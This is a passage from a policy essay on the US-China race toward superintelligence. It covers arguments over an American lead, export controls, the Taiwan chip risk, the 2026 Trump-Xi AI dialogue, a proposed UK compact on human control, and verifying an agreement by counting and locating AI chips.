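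The main hawkish reply comes from Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because America could spend part of it on safety at the most dangerous moment. A country with a two-year lead would have time to stop and check its work, unlike one with a two-week lead. It could also use its strength to negotiate an international safety agreement. On this view, a close race is dangerous, and widening the lead makes everyone safer.

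Rendall and colleagues object that this plan depends on too many things going right. China would have to refrain from attacking while America developed superintelligence. America would then have to persuade or force China to accept its safety rules, and would itself have to care about safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration does.

Aschenbrenner is right that a lead can be useful for safety, but only if someone uses it to make models safer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete mostly with each other, so if Anthropic stops for three months to make a model safer, it may fall behind OpenAI while still being ahead of every Chinese company. Without common rules or an agreement among the American companies, a longer lead over China does not give any one of them more time.

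America can widen the lead by building AI faster or by slowing China down with measures such as export controls. Building faster leaves less time for safety work. Export controls alone do not, but they could make war more likely if Beijing saw them as an attempt to keep China weak for good.

The evidence so far does not suggest that the controls have provoked a race to superintelligence. Four years after the first controls, Beijing had not pooled its companies' chips or begun an obvious crash programme. It has put great effort into making its own chips, but it started doing so before 2022. Some people say America should sell China chips so that a large American lead does not frighten Beijing into working harder. Alexander argues that they cannot consistently also oppose safety rules on the grounds that the rules would shrink that lead.

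### Taiwan and the risk of war

Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as Chinese territory and has threatened to take by force. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. The dependence on Taiwan affects that risk in several ways, some of which reduce it.

A war over Taiwan would probably stop its chip factories, even if no bomb hit them, because they rely on foreign machines, chemicals and engineers. The United States therefore has a strong reason to defend Taiwan, which should help to deter China. But the factories also make Taiwan more valuable to both countries, so each may be less willing to back down. And as TSMC moves production to Arizona, the United States will have less to lose if Taiwan falls, so China might doubt that the United States would fight.

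Export controls also give China less to lose from a war over Taiwan. When Huawei could buy from TSMC, a war would have cut off China's own supply of the best chips. China now gets few of them legally, so in AI it would lose less than the United States would. Chinese companies do still buy many ordinary chips from Taiwan.

A blockade still would not give China the lead quickly. At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. Even if America had added none since, Huawei would need about 14 years to close the gap at its 2026 rate of production, or about four if its output doubled every year. A blockade could slow the growth of America's chip stock, but it would not affect a dangerous project running on chips already in Texas or Tennessee.

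For that reason, a Chinese government that feared American superintelligence would have to impose a blockade early for it to help, perhaps years before anyone knew whether the fear was justified. This is the most worrying link between Taiwan and an AI race, but it is speculative. Beijing's claim to the island is much older than AI, and a blockade would severely damage China's own trade. A government would probably need other reasons for war as well, but American officials give Beijing an additional reason when they say that whoever wins AI wins everything.

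### Negotiating from ahead

People who want immediate negotiations argue that America has the most to offer while it leads. It can trade access to chips for Chinese promises, and it can slow down a little without falling behind. If China catches up in the 2030s, America will lose both advantages.

Agreement is difficult because a leader usually wants terms that preserve its lead. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international agency. America would have given up its bombs only after inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused. It tested its own in 1949. Beijing could likewise see a freeze on AI as a promise to stay in second place.

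Expectations were low when Xi came to Washington in September 2026, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). The visit's main results on AI were the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue is to cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

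The two governments did not agree on any binding limits. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump said he would leave American regulation where it was. The channel is still worth having, because if an AI system from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, a quick message could keep the victim from taking it for an attack. But the channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and it does not slow either country down.

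Six weeks later the details were still unsettled. On 11 November Bessent said he hoped to work with China on a channel for warnings about risks and to exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety, but does not say what these are. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

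Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Xi has said similar things about human control, so China might sign. The United States would be harder to persuade. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A compact of general principles might avoid that objection, but it would commit its members to very little.

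### Checking an agreement by counting chips

A serious agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. If the two countries agreed not to train models above a certain size, inspectors would need to know how many AI chips each country had, where they were and what they were used for.

The small number of manufacturers makes chips much easier to count, because inspectors could compare the records of a few packaging plants and memory makers. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have to track uranium from mines in many countries.

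But the count would have to be very accurate. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If inspectors lost track of 5 percent, the missing million would be enough for ten secret clusters of 100,000 each. Estimates of smuggling into China already differ by more than a million.

Inspectors could check a chip's location by having a computer in a known place send it a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. Repeating the test from several places could narrow down the location. The method would work best if manufacturers built it into new chips, and somebody would still have to visit the older ones. Satellites can find large data centres but are poor at counting the chips inside, as Epoch AI's wide range for Horinger shows.

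Inspectors would struggle most to find out what the chips are doing, since the same chips can train models or serve customers. They could examine usage records, but companies would worry about exposing their secrets and governments about exposing their military work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the necessary monitoring. They also expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. If the compute needed for a given model fell by two-thirds every year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. Counting chips could therefore support an agreement on the largest projects for some years, but not a permanent ban.

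China's own chips are a growing problem for this approach. Inspectors in Taiwan cannot count the chips SMIC makes in Shanghai, so Beijing would have to let inspectors into its factories too. Export controls give China more reason to build its own chip factories, so a policy that widens the American lead today could make a later agreement harder to verify. Washington could instead sell China a limited number of chips on condition that inspectors could track them. Its rules for the H200 already require sellers to check who will use the chips. Hawks would rightly object that every chip sold shrinks the lead. Whether the trade was worthwhile would depend on how many chips China got and how much the inspectors could see.
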